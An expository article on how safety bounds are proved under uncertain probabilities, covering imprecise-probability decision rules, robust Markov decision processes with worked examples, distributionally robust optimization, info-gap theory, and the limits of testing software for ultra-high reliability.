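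Chandler gives another argument, which matters more for modelling. Suppose we know only that a machine's average time between failures is somewhere from 1 to 10 years. If we spread probability evenly over the times, there is a 50% chance that the average exceeds 5.5 years. But we could also describe the machine by its failure rate, which is between 0.1 and 1 per year. If we spread probability evenly over the rates, the chance that the average time exceeds 5.5 years is only 9%. An analyst who uses a single distribution has to pick one of these, even if they claim to know only the range, while the set of all distributions over the range is the same under both descriptions.

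Elga's objection to imprecise probabilities is that no good rule tells people how to act on them. Suppose that your probability for rain is the interval from 10% to 80%, and that someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise probability of rain accepts at least one, since A is worthwhile if rain is less than 60% likely and B is worthwhile if it is more than 40% likely. Under your set, the expected value of A alone ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and B alone from −$7.50 to $10. Permissive rules such as E-admissibility therefore let you refuse both. Refusing both doesn't lose you money, but it gives up a certain gain, which Elga considers plainly irrational. He also rejects stricter rules. Betting by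 the midpoint of the interval, for instance, would again give every bet an exact price, which the evidence supposedly couldn't justify.

Several philosophers replied that Elga had overlooked maximin expected utility. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the reasoning. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing B could leave you with an expected loss of $5, so you accept B. If you have refused A, B alone could have an expected loss of $7.50, so you refuse B. You can foresee this when someone offers you A, so you are choosing between $5 and nothing, and you accept both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point, but noted that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be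 sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also defend rules that permit, but do not require, refusing both bets.

Mahtani raises a different difficulty. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in unstable ways, so they can't predict their own later choices, as the reasoning above requires. This is a serious objection to maximin as an account of human rationality, but it has less force for a machine whose designers have fixed its decision rule in advance. The validity of a safety bound doesn't depend on this debate, since the bound holds for every distribution in the set whether or not a rational person could believe in the set as a whole.

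Elga's bets illustrate a mistake that safety reviewers could make. Suppose one change to a car prevents 15 collisions if other drivers are cautious and causes 10 if they are aggressive, while a second change causes 10 if they are cautious and prevents 15 if they are aggressive. Together the changes prevent 5 collisions in either case, but a review board that judges each change separately by its worst case would reject both.

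## How is a safety bound proved for every model in a set?

The credal sets discussed so far describe a single event, such as an accident within a year. A controller that acts every second faces uncertain probabilities repeatedly, and its earlier actions affect which ones it faces later. Researchers model such a system as a robust Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities can take any values in an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the solution methods, many of which come from AI and operations research.

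### A game against nature

An ordinary Markov decision process has a finite number of states and, in each state, a choice of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If these probabilities are exact, an analyst can find the safest policy by working backwards from the end. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of harm within k steps of state s. V₀ is 1 for states in which harm has occurred and 0 for all others. The Bellman equation then adds one step at a time:

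Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × Vₖ(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′.

In the robust version, a set U(s, a) of distributions replaces the single distribution for each state and action. We can think of the calculation as a game. The controller chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent called nature chooses whichever distribution in the set makes harm most likely:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over a of max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × Vₖ(s′)

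Researchers call the repeated use of this equation robust value iteration.

We can show by induction that the bound holds for every model in the set. V₀ is exact. Suppose that Vₖ is at least the true probability of harm within k steps when the controller takes the chosen actions. The true distribution for one more step is one that nature could have chosen, so the true probability of harm within k + 1 steps can't exceed the maximum in the equation, which is Vₖ₊₁.

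### Three steps of robust value iteration

Take an invented machine that is either normal or degraded. Each hour, a normal machine runs and may become degraded. When it is degraded, the controller can repair it while it runs or shut it down for good. Engineers can give only a range for each probability:

| State and action | Normal | Degraded | Shut down | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, run | 90–95% | 5–10% | – | – |
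| Degraded, repair | 50–90% | 5–40% | – | 1–2% |
| Degraded, shut down | – | – | 97–98% | 2–3% |

With ranges like these, finding the worst-case probabilities only requires sorting the outcomes from worst to best. For the repair, every outcome starts at its minimum, which uses 50 + 5 + 1 = 56% and leaves 44% to assign. The worst outcome gets as much of this as its range allows, then the next worst. The accident rises to 2% and the degraded state to 40%, and the remaining 8% raises the normal state to 58%.

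The worst-case probabilities of an accident are then:

| Hours left | Normal | Degraded, repair | Degraded, shut down | Safer action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 3% | Repair |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.8% | 3% | Repair |
| 3 | 0.46% | 3.24% | 3% | Shut down |

With two hours left, a repair carries a 2% risk now and a 40% chance that the machine is still degraded an hour later, when the risk is again 2%. The bound is therefore 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 2.8%. With three hours left, the bound for a repair is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.028 + 0.58 × 0.002 = 3.24%, and shutting down becomes the safer action. For a normal machine with three hours left, the bound is 0.1 × 0.028 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.46%.

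A machine that starts out normal therefore meets a 0.5% limit for three hours, whatever the true probabilities are within the ranges. A fourth hour would raise the bound to 0.71%. With the most favorable probabilities in the ranges, the same policy would have a 0.10% probability of an accident over three hours, so the true probability lies between 0.10% and 0.46%.

The equation lets nature choose new probabilities every hour, although the real ones may be fixed. In this example, nature makes the same choice each time. Suilen and colleagues cite a more general result by Garud Iyengar, who showed that for models of this kind, this freedom doesn't change the worst-case value over an unlimited horizon. The same bound therefore also covers probabilities that drift within their ranges.

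### When experts disagree about which part is weak

Nature also chooses separately for each state and action, so any value in one range can occur with any value in another. Researchers call such a set of models rectangular. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, this independence allows the Bellman equation to be extended to sets of models.

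Rectangular sets can badly exaggerate a disagreement between experts. Suppose that an accident happens only if two barriers fail one after the other:

| | First barrier fails | Second barrier fails | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Expert B | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Worst case in the rectangular set | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Both experts put the probability of an accident at 0.1%, well within a 0.5% limit. The worst case in the rectangular set is 1%, which neither expert believes, so the system does not meet the limit. With four barriers in the same pattern, the worst case would be a hundred times higher than either expert's figure.

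The bound of 1% is still valid because the set contains both experts' models, but it is looser than it needs to be. If one expert were more pessimistic about every barrier, the worst case would be that expert's own model, and the rectangular set would not loosen the bound. It does so when the experts disagree about which barrier is weakest. Even then, the combination of 0.1 and 0.1 may belong in the set, because if A has studied only the first barrier and B only the second, each may be right about the one they know.

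### Keeping each expert's model whole

A multiple-environment Markov decision process avoids these mixtures. It is a list of models with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One model is picked at the start and stays fixed, so the worst case in the barrier example is 0.1%.

Checking a fixed policy this way is easy because the verifier only has to evaluate it in each expert's model and take the highest result, much as Murray and colleagues ran each expert's estimates through their whole risk model. If the experts give ranges, the verifier can build one rectangular set per expert and run robust value iteration on each. This seems the best default for a panel, since it preserves each expert's view and needs only one run per expert. If somebody thinks a mixture of two experts' views is plausible, the analyst can check that mixture too.

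Finding the best policy is much harder, partly because it may have to be random. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. One expert puts the probability of an accident at 0.8% on the left route and 0.1% on the right, and the other says the reverse. Each route breaks a 0.5% limit in one expert's model. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, both experts calculate a probability of 0.45%, which is within the limit. The coin makes neither route safer, but it hedges against trusting the wrong expert. With a rectangular set, the coin wouldn't help, because nature could assign 0.8% to both routes. Suilen and colleagues give a similar example, in which the controller can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature chooses the probabilities without seeing the controller's action, but only 55 if nature can see it.

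The best policy may also have to depend on past events, because they are evidence about which expert is right. If the first barrier has failed often, expert A's model fits better than B's, and the controller can rely more on the second barrier. A policy that depends only on the current state would not use this evidence.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, in a 2010 paper also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and in later work, studied how the difficulty depends on the shape of the set. The following results concern the time it takes to calculate a given policy's worst case, when rewards count for less the later they come:

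| Which probabilities can depend on each other | Convex set | Nonconvex set |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate for each state and action) | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Those for different actions in the same state | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Those in different states | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that the structures in the first two rows are the only ones that stay tractable for every choice of rewards, so looking for another general-purpose structure is unlikely to help.

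The two experts' barrier models belong in the bottom right of the table because they form a nonconvex set that links different states. NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, where there are far too many extreme models to list, so a verifier can still check five experts' models one at a time. Finding a good policy gets harder as the list grows. Suilen and colleagues report that, for some goals the controller must reach with certainty, this problem can be solved in polynomial time with two models but is NP-hard if the list can have any length.

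Making the set convex also has a drawback. If we include every average of the two experts' failure rates, the set contains a model in which each barrier fails with probability 0.055. Both then fail with probability 0.003, three times what either expert calculates.

Sometimes the analyst can say how likely each model is. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, a drone's transition probabilities depend on the weather. Weather records supply a distribution over models, and the analyst can ask for a policy that is safe on, say, 99% of days. The answer depends on whether the operator sees the weather before choosing a policy, because a single policy for all weathers is harder to find. For most disagreements between experts, no comparable records exist.

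### Ranges that come from data

Engineers can also estimate the ranges from trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to do it. After n independent trials, the true probability lies within the following distance of the observed frequency, with confidence of at least 1 − δ:

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 trials and 99% confidence, the distance is 5.1 percentage points. A model may have hundreds of such ranges, and the proof requires all of them to be correct. For 99% confidence in 500 ranges together, we can allow each one a 0.002% chance of error, which increases the distance only to 7.6 points.

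For rare accidents, a margin of even 5 percentage points is far too large. If none of the 1,000 trials ends in an accident, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the accident probability, while an exact calculation gives about 0.5%. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as the amount of data.

Wiesemann and colleagues use this to guarantee a policy's performance. They use a record of past behaviour to construct a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β, then find the policy with the best worst case over that set. If the set contains the true parameters, the policy does at least as well as its worst case, so the bound holds with confidence of at least 1 − β.

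Such a guarantee has two numbers, for instance a probability of harm of at most 0.5%, with 99% confidence. The 99% refers to the method that produced the set. For up to 1 in 100 data sets, the method would produce a set that does not contain the true model, and the 0.5% bound might then be wrong. Higher confidence requires a larger set, which weakens the bound. The confidence applies only if the system will face the same conditions as in the trials.

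### What the tools can check

Model checkers are programs that calculate whether a model meets a requirement. Two of the best known, PRISM and Storm, can check models with interval probabilities. Suilen and colleagues rate PRISM's support for such models as slightly more advanced than Storm's. Storm is stronger on parametric models, in which several transitions can depend on the same unknown.

Value iteration ends by itself when the number of steps is fixed. Calculating the probability that a machine will ever cause harm could continue forever, so the tool needs a rule for stopping. PRISM stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) warn in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this can happen while the values are still wrong. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 2 million chance of an accident every hour and runs forever. An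 accident is eventually certain, but a tool that stops when values change by less than 1 in a million would stop after the first hour and report a probability close to zero. Because the values start at zero and climb, stopping too early underestimates the probability of harm.

Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore calculate a second series of values that starts too high and comes down. The true value lies between the two series, and their solver stops when they are within a chosen distance of each other, one millionth in their tests. If the controller can circle among a few states forever, the upper values of those states can depend on one another and never fall, so the solver merges such states into one.

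For many problems, this method requires that all the distributions for an action have the same possible next states. The distributions can then differ in how likely an outcome is, but not in whether it is possible. This requirement is reasonable for a well-understood machine, but not when experts disagree about whether some kind of failure can happen.

The solver is also fast. An earlier program wrote out the whole game between controller and nature, including every corner of every set, and ran out of memory on a model with 100 states. The new solver avoids writing out the game and took less than a second. On larger models, an ordinary desktop computer needed these times:

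| Model | States | Set around each estimate | New solver | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (frozenlake) | 22,500 | Intervals | 52 s | 25 s |
| Firewire protocol | 46,878 | Intervals | 78 s | 111 s |
| File-transfer protocol (brp) | 217,155 | Intervals | 88 s | 40 s |
| Randomized algorithm (rabin) | 668,836 | All distributions within a fixed distance | 45 s | Not supported |
| Network protocol (csma) | 1,460,287 | All distributions within a fixed distance | 32 s | Not supported |

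The guarantee therefore takes little time to compute. But a million states is not many, since 20 yes-or-no variables produce 1,048,576. Engineers can shrink a larger model by merging similar states and widening the ranges to cover the differences between them. A bound for the smaller model also holds for the original, though it is looser.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends these methods to several agents that act at the same time. If two players have opposite goals, the uncertain probabilities are assumed to take the values that most help the opponent. The paper's extension of PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for games, checked models with over 2 million states within two hours. In every completed test, it took less than twice as long as the same check with exact probabilities.

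The problem is harder when the players' goals differ without being opposite. The verifier then looks for strategies that no player would want to abandon under any model in the set, and there may be none. The largest models that He and Parker handled in this case had about 400,000 states. For one model of two robots crossing a grid, verification took 9 seconds with exact probabilities and 48 minutes with ranges. In the same family of models, allowing each probability to be off by 0.01 lowered the robots' combined score by 3% on the smallest grid and 18% on the largest, because small errors build up over longer paths.

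### Building a model from parts

Large models usually consist of smaller ones, often from different teams, and two parts may depend on the same unknown. Suppose a car is allowed at most 10 collisions per 100,000 trips. Its merging system causes 8 if other drivers are aggressive and 1 if they are cautious, while its junction system causes 1 if they are aggressive and 8 if they are cautious. If drivers are the same in both places, the total is 9 either way, which is within the limit. But if each team's model has its own unknown, the proof must also cover drivers who are aggressive at merges and cautious at junctions, and the car fails because the total in that case is 16.

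This mistake errs on the side of caution, but the opposite mistake is dangerous. If drivers behave differently at merges and at junctions, and the modeller uses one unknown for both, the proof gives 9 when the true figure could be 16.

In *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024, partly funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme), Liell-Cock and Staton explain why credal sets alone can't keep track of whether unknowns are shared or separate. Programmers expect to be able to swap two independent steps, and to move a step from before an "if" into both of its branches. If we do this to a program with one unknown, we write the unknown twice, once in each branch, and nothing shows that the two copies are the same. Any language that allows both rearrangements must therefore treat one shared unknown and two separate ones as equivalent.

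They solve this by giving every unknown a name, so that copies with the same name stand for the same unknown. In their example, a fair coin is flipped. On heads, the outcome is red or green, depending on an unknown. On tails, it is red or blue, again depending on an unknown. If both branches use the same unknown, green and blue are always equally likely, so a bet that wins 10 on green and loses 10 on blue has an expected value of 0. If the unknowns are separate, the expected value can be anything from −5 to 5.

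Liell-Cock and Staton prove that combining named models never gives a larger set than combining the credal sets directly, and sometimes gives a smaller one. They also prove that their rules for when two programs are equivalent can't be relaxed without either treating different credal sets as the same or giving up the freedom to rearrange programs.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the theory into a small programming language. In one example program, a robot makes two moves towards a goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program has two named unknowns, and the robot reaches the goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. If a programmer puts two parts in sequence and both use the same name, the compiler rejects the program, because it isn't clear whether the second part should reuse the first result or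 draw a new one. This check prevents the dangerous mistake of linking two unknowns by accident. The programmer can then either share one unknown, by drawing it once and passing the result to both parts, or keep two separate unknowns by renaming one of them.

Each added unknown doubles the number of runs needed for an exact bound, because the program has to try every combination of the unknowns' extreme values. Four unknowns need 16 runs, and 20 need about a million. Liell-Cock and Staton offer two shortcuts. The first carries intervals through the calculation in a single pass. Its answer always contains the true range but can be too wide, because it treats repeated uses of the same unknown as independent. For the bet on green and blue, it gives −5 to 5 instead of 0. The second searches for the worst case by small improvements, and it can stop at a case that isn't the worst. In their test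 on urns with more and more colours, it stayed accurate only up to nine colours. An engineer could use it to look for a dangerous case, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

The language *noDice* (2026) instead leaves its unknowns unnamed and represents a program as a convex set of distributions. Liell-Cock and Staton credit it with state-of-the-art algorithms but object that programmers can no longer safely reorder independent steps. For engineering design, *Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems* (2026) attaches explicit external parameters to the components, which is similar to naming the unknowns.

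A compiler can detect a repeated name, but it can't detect that "fog" in one team's model and "visibility" in another's are the same thing. If both are unknowns, missing the link only makes the bound looser. If each team instead models the fog as an ordinary random event, the language treats the two events as independent, and the calculated risk is far too low, as it was for the two sensors in the fog.

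## How large should the set of models be?

A safety bound that holds for every model in a set may not hold in practice unless the set includes an accurate model of the real world. But if the set includes every possible model, no useful system can be proved safe. Sometimes the ranges that experts give determine how large the set should be. Often, though, engineers have one carefully built model that they suspect is somewhat wrong, and they must decide how much the other models in the set can differ from it.

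### A reference model, a distance and a radius

Distributionally robust optimization is a standard method for this case. The analyst takes the trusted model as a reference distribution, chooses a way to measure how far other distributions are from it, and puts every distribution within some radius into the uncertainty set U. The best decision x is the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss, where Z stands for whatever is uncertain:

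min over x of max over P in U of E_P[loss(x, Z)]

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The two distances most commonly used today allow for quite different errors.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from the reference Q is:

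KL(P, Q) = Σ P(ω) × ln(P(ω) / Q(ω))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes ω, and the unit is the nat. A KL ball allows the reference Q to be wrong about how often foreseen outcomes happen. But if Q gives an outcome zero probability and P does not, the divergence is infinite, so no KL ball, however large, contains such a P.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of sand, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose a seal fails at 120 °C, and the hottest 1% of an engineer's readings are all exactly 100 °C. Every distribution in a KL ball around these readings gives failure a probability of zero. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.1 °C also includes distributions with some probability moved the 20 degrees from 100 to 120. The work can be at most 0.1, so the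 probability of failure can be as high as 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.5%.

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that a KL ball around the data never contains the true distribution of a quantity that varies continuously, such as temperature. Wasserstein balls avoid this problem, but they need a meaningful scale. A seal failure caused by fitting the wrong part can't be placed on a temperature scale, so neither ball covers it.

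### Why rare events are fragile

Suppose the reference model gives harm a probability of 0.1%, and the limit is 0.5%. The divergence between the two is:

0.005 × ln(0.005/0.001) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.999) ≈ 0.0041 nats

A radius of 0.0041 therefore uses up the whole margin, and a radius of 0.014 admits a probability of 1%. These radii would hardly matter for a common event:

| Probability in the reference | Highest probability within 0.0041 nats | Increase |
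|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 1.09 times |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 times |
| 1 in a million | 0.073% | about 730 times |
| 1 in a billion | 0.035% | about 345,000 times |

Lowering the reference model's probability of harm from one in a million to one in a billion only halves the worst-case probability. Using the Wasserstein distance does not solve this problem when the only outcomes are harm and no harm. If we set the distance between them to 1, a radius of 0.004 puts the worst-case probability of harm 0.4 percentage points above the reference probability, however small that is.

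How much testing would reveal an error of this size? Suppose we start by treating accident rates of 0.1% and 0.5% as equally likely, run 1,000 independent trials, and choose the rate that makes the result more probable. We would choose the higher rate if we saw three or more accidents. We would be wrong about 8% of the time if the true rate were 0.1% and 12% of the time if it were 0.5%, an average of 10%. Getting the average down to 5% takes about 1,700 trials. Telling 0.1% from 1% with the same 5% average takes about 570.

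A team with a few hundred trials could easily have a reference model that is wrong by a factor of five and never notice. A proof based on that model alone would still give a figure of 0.1%. Guarantees about rare events are fragile because errors too small to detect can put the true risk above the limit.

The problem is worse when the size of the harm has no upper limit. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, consider engineers who have 200 years of wind records and need to estimate the wind speed that a skyscraper will face once in 1,000 years. They prove that a KL ball around a commonly used distribution typically contains distributions with an infinite mean or variance, no matter how small the radius. The worst-case expected loss can then be infinite.

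Their remedy is a family of stricter divergences with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives KL. If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x⁴ under the reference model, doubling x makes the event 16 times rarer. With α = 2, the worst-case probability falls roughly as 1/x², so doubling x makes the event only about 4 times rarer. This bound is cautious but still useful. Blanchet and Murthy suggest using expert opinion about extreme events to choose α, but experts have the least evidence about such events.

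### Setting the radius from data

One approach is to choose a radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. For a simple yes-or-no outcome, this works well if we swap P and Q in the KL formula. Suppose 1,000 trials produce no accidents. The observed accident rate is then zero, and every distribution in an ordinary KL ball around the data also has an accident probability of zero. The swapped ball with a radius of 0.003 includes distributions with accident probabilities up to 0.3%, which are the rates that would produce no accidents in 1,000 trials at least 5% of the time.

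With many variables, it takes a lot of data to be confident in a small set of models. According to *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025), the Wasserstein radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of observations and d the number of variables. With ten variables, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. The formulas may also contain unknown constants.

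The bound only has to hold for the decision actually chosen, and it can do so even if the true distribution is outside the ball. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the radius needed for this weaker requirement is never larger than the one needed to contain the true distribution. However, this smaller radius applies to a single decision problem, so engineers who change the specification have to find it again.

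*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) looks for such a radius by trial. The method computes the bound for a range of radii and checks how often each bound holds on held-back data. If no bound holds often enough, it keeps doubling the largest radius. This is a sensible precaution because a rule that automatically shrinks the radius as data accumulate may make it too small to cover a persistent error in the model.

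The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent wanted to describe people who distrust their own model of the economy, and needed to know how much distrust is reasonable. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, use detection-error probabilities to decide. They treat the reference model and its worst-case rival as equally likely, and calculate how often the best statistical test would pick the wrong one with the number of observations available. The set is too large if the test would rarely be wrong, because the data could then have exposed the rival. A rival that the test would often confuse with the reference model is worth guarding against.

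The calculation for 0.1% and 0.5% was of this kind. An analyst with 1,000 trials who keeps every model with an average error of at least 10% would just keep the 0.5% model. For complicated models, the exact error is hard to compute, so Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound due to Herman Chernoff. For N independent trials, one version is:

average error ≤ ½ × (Σ √(P(ω) × Q(ω)))^N

In the example, the bound gives 23% instead of the true 10%. This error is on the safe side, because it makes models look harder to tell apart, so more of them stay in the set.

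This method needs only the number of observations, so analysts can use it before testing begins and with a reference model that came from an expert. But the 10% cutoff is a convention, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their test is deliberately simple. It compares two equally likely models and treats both mistakes as equally bad. For a safety proof, mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one is much worse than the reverse, so it would make more sense to base the cutoff on the first mistake alone.

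### When the world changes afterwards

Both methods assume that the system will face the same conditions that produced the data. If conditions change, having more data can make the set miss the true accident rate by more. After 100,000 trials with 100 accidents, a 95% confidence set covers accident rates of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. If drivers then become more aggressive and the rate rises to 0.5%, it is far outside the set. The set from 1,000 trials with one accident would have reached about 0.44%, closer to the new rate only because fewer trials give a wider set.

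A detection test has the same limitation, because it calculates how well past observations could distinguish two models, and no amount of past data can rule out a change that has not happened yet.

The radius must be at least as large as the change it is meant to cover, so somebody has to estimate the size of that change. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this one variable at a time, using the estimated probability that each variable's shift will stay within a given interval. Its tests suggest that rough estimates still help. But the estimates come from people who know the field, so the choice of radius still depends on the experts whose disagreement made the set necessary.

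### How wrong can the model be before the guarantee fails?

Instead of choosing a radius, an analyst can calculate the largest one for which the guarantee still holds and let others judge whether it is enough. This is the central idea of info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. It begins with a best estimate and a family of sets that grow around it:

robustness = the largest h such that every model within h of the estimate meets the requirement

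The car that causes 1 collision per 100,000 trips in cautious traffic and 15 in aggressive traffic causes 1 + 14a collisions when a share a of traffic is aggressive. It reaches the limit of 10 when a is 64%, so if the best estimate of a is 10%, the robustness is 54 percentage points. Reviewers only need to decide whether the estimate could be wrong by that much, and don't need to agree on a probability for aggressive traffic.

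The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticized info-gap decision theory for years. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that the theory's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's maximin, is equivalent to an old measure called the radius of stability, and examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. Sniedovich (2012) calls this local analysis incautious under severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little more than a guess.

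If the starting estimate is worthless, info-gap can rank two systems in the wrong order. In a hypothetical example, one car meets its safety limit as long as at most 30% of traffic is aggressive, and fails above that. Another switches to a defensive mode when aggressive traffic exceeds 20%, and fails only between 15% and 20%. Starting from an estimate of 10%, the first car has a robustness of 20 percentage points and the second only 5. Info-gap therefore ranks the first car higher, although it is safe over only 30% of the range and the second is safe over 95%.

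Defenders reply that the theory sets no limit on h, so analysts don't have to name a worst case in advance, and that a poor estimate may still be the best information available. Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended the theory's use in ecology, and Sniedovich's *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014) repeated the objection that the theory reinvents a local measure. The objection holds under deep uncertainty, because letting h grow doesn't help if the calculation stops at the first failure. But the method is still useful if evidence supports the estimate. When experts disagree, the analyst can repeat the calculation from each expert's estimate. The first car would then fail at once for any expert who expects 60% aggressive traffic.

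Robust decision making, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND, uses computers to stress-test strategies over a very large number of plausible futures instead of depending on a central estimate (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). Analysts first agree with decision makers on the goals, the options and the uncertain factors, then simulate each option in many scenarios. They search the results for clusters of failures that a few conditions can describe, such as "more than 60% of traffic is aggressive and the road is wet". Finally, they compare the trade-offs, and often use what they have learned to design a better option and repeat the process.

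This search would find the second car's bad band as well as the first car's large one, but it can't prove that no others exist. With 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, the search will almost certainly find a failure region that fills 1% of the space, but it will miss one that fills 0.01% about 90% of the time. The share of scenarios that fail also isn't a probability of failure, since nobody claimed the scenarios were equally likely. A good way to combine the two methods would be to search for the conditions for failure and then use a verifier to prove that the system is safe whenever they are absent, so that operators know what to monitor.

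### The price of robustness

Protection against more models costs money or performance. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this cost in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), which also introduced a way to reduce it. Their set limits how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once, a number they called Γ. If n quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their estimates, the probability that the requirement fails is at most:

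exp(−Γ² / 2n)

Suppose a platform must hold 100 crates that each weigh between 9 and 11 kg, with a best estimate of 10. To be safe in every case, it has to hold 1,100 kg. If the builder accepts a 1% chance of overload, Γ is about 31, and 1,031 kg is enough. The extra strength required drops from 10% to about 3%. But this reduction depends on the crates' weights varying independently. If somebody weighed all the crates on a scale that reads 10% low, they are all heavier than estimated, and the platform has to hold the full 1,100 kg. Safety engineers should therefore be suspicious of a large reduction until they know what the uncertain quantities have in common.

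A set of models can also have the wrong shape. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an inventory example in which a decision designed to be robust under one set was less robust under another set than a decision that minimized the average cost over a sample of demand figures. Sacrificing performance to protect against one kind of error may therefore give no protection against another.

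Much recent work tries to make sets less conservative by fitting them to forecast errors. In conformal prediction, the analyst holds back some past cases, measures how wrong the forecast was in each, and chooses a radius that covers, say, 95% of the errors, with a small correction for the number of cases. Whatever the forecasting model, the radius will cover the next error with at least 95% probability, provided that the next case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that standard conformal sets ignore the decision and can be needlessly large, and proposes learning a shape suited to the decision. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the radius vary with current conditions. In a test on investment portfolios,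 this method reached high coverage with a smaller average radius than fixed-radius methods.

In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) tested their method on a standard problem of choosing items under a capacity limit. It obtained 23% to 98% more value than two earlier robust methods, and nearly as much as a method with no protection. They also tested it on an online grocer's inventory, where past cases are plentiful and a mistake does far less harm than an accident would.

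Rare harm is harder to cover because, with n held-back cases, conformal prediction can't guarantee coverage above n/(n + 1) with a finite radius. Guaranteeing 99.9% coverage therefore takes at least 999 cases, and covering all but one in a million takes at least 999,999. Zhao and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, the performance given up per unit of added reliability equals the decision's sensitivity to forecast error divided by the density of errors at the edge of the set. Large errors are usually sparse, so each further step towards certainty tends to require a bigger increase in the radius, and a greater loss of performance, than the one before.

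## What can be claimed about software when prior beliefs are only partly known?

Regulators expect catastrophic failures in a civil aircraft's critical systems to occur less than once in a billion hours. This demand is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years at this rate. But no feasible amount of testing can confirm a rate this low, so an assessor also has to rely on what they believed before the tests began. Usually they can justify only part of that belief, such as being 90% confident that the software fails less often than some limit. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate what follows from such a partial belief.

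### Why testing alone is not enough

Suppose that software fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an assessor who began with no opinion about the rate, Littlewood and Strigini derive the following formula:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without a strong prior, an assessor who has seen software run for 1,000 hours without failure can claim only an even chance that it will survive the next 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the software must first run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. An assessor with a strong prior could claim more, but the claim would come mostly from the prior. Someone who wants to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that claim before testing starts.

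Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Waiting for one copy to fail would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Extrapolating from one experimental program's failures, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

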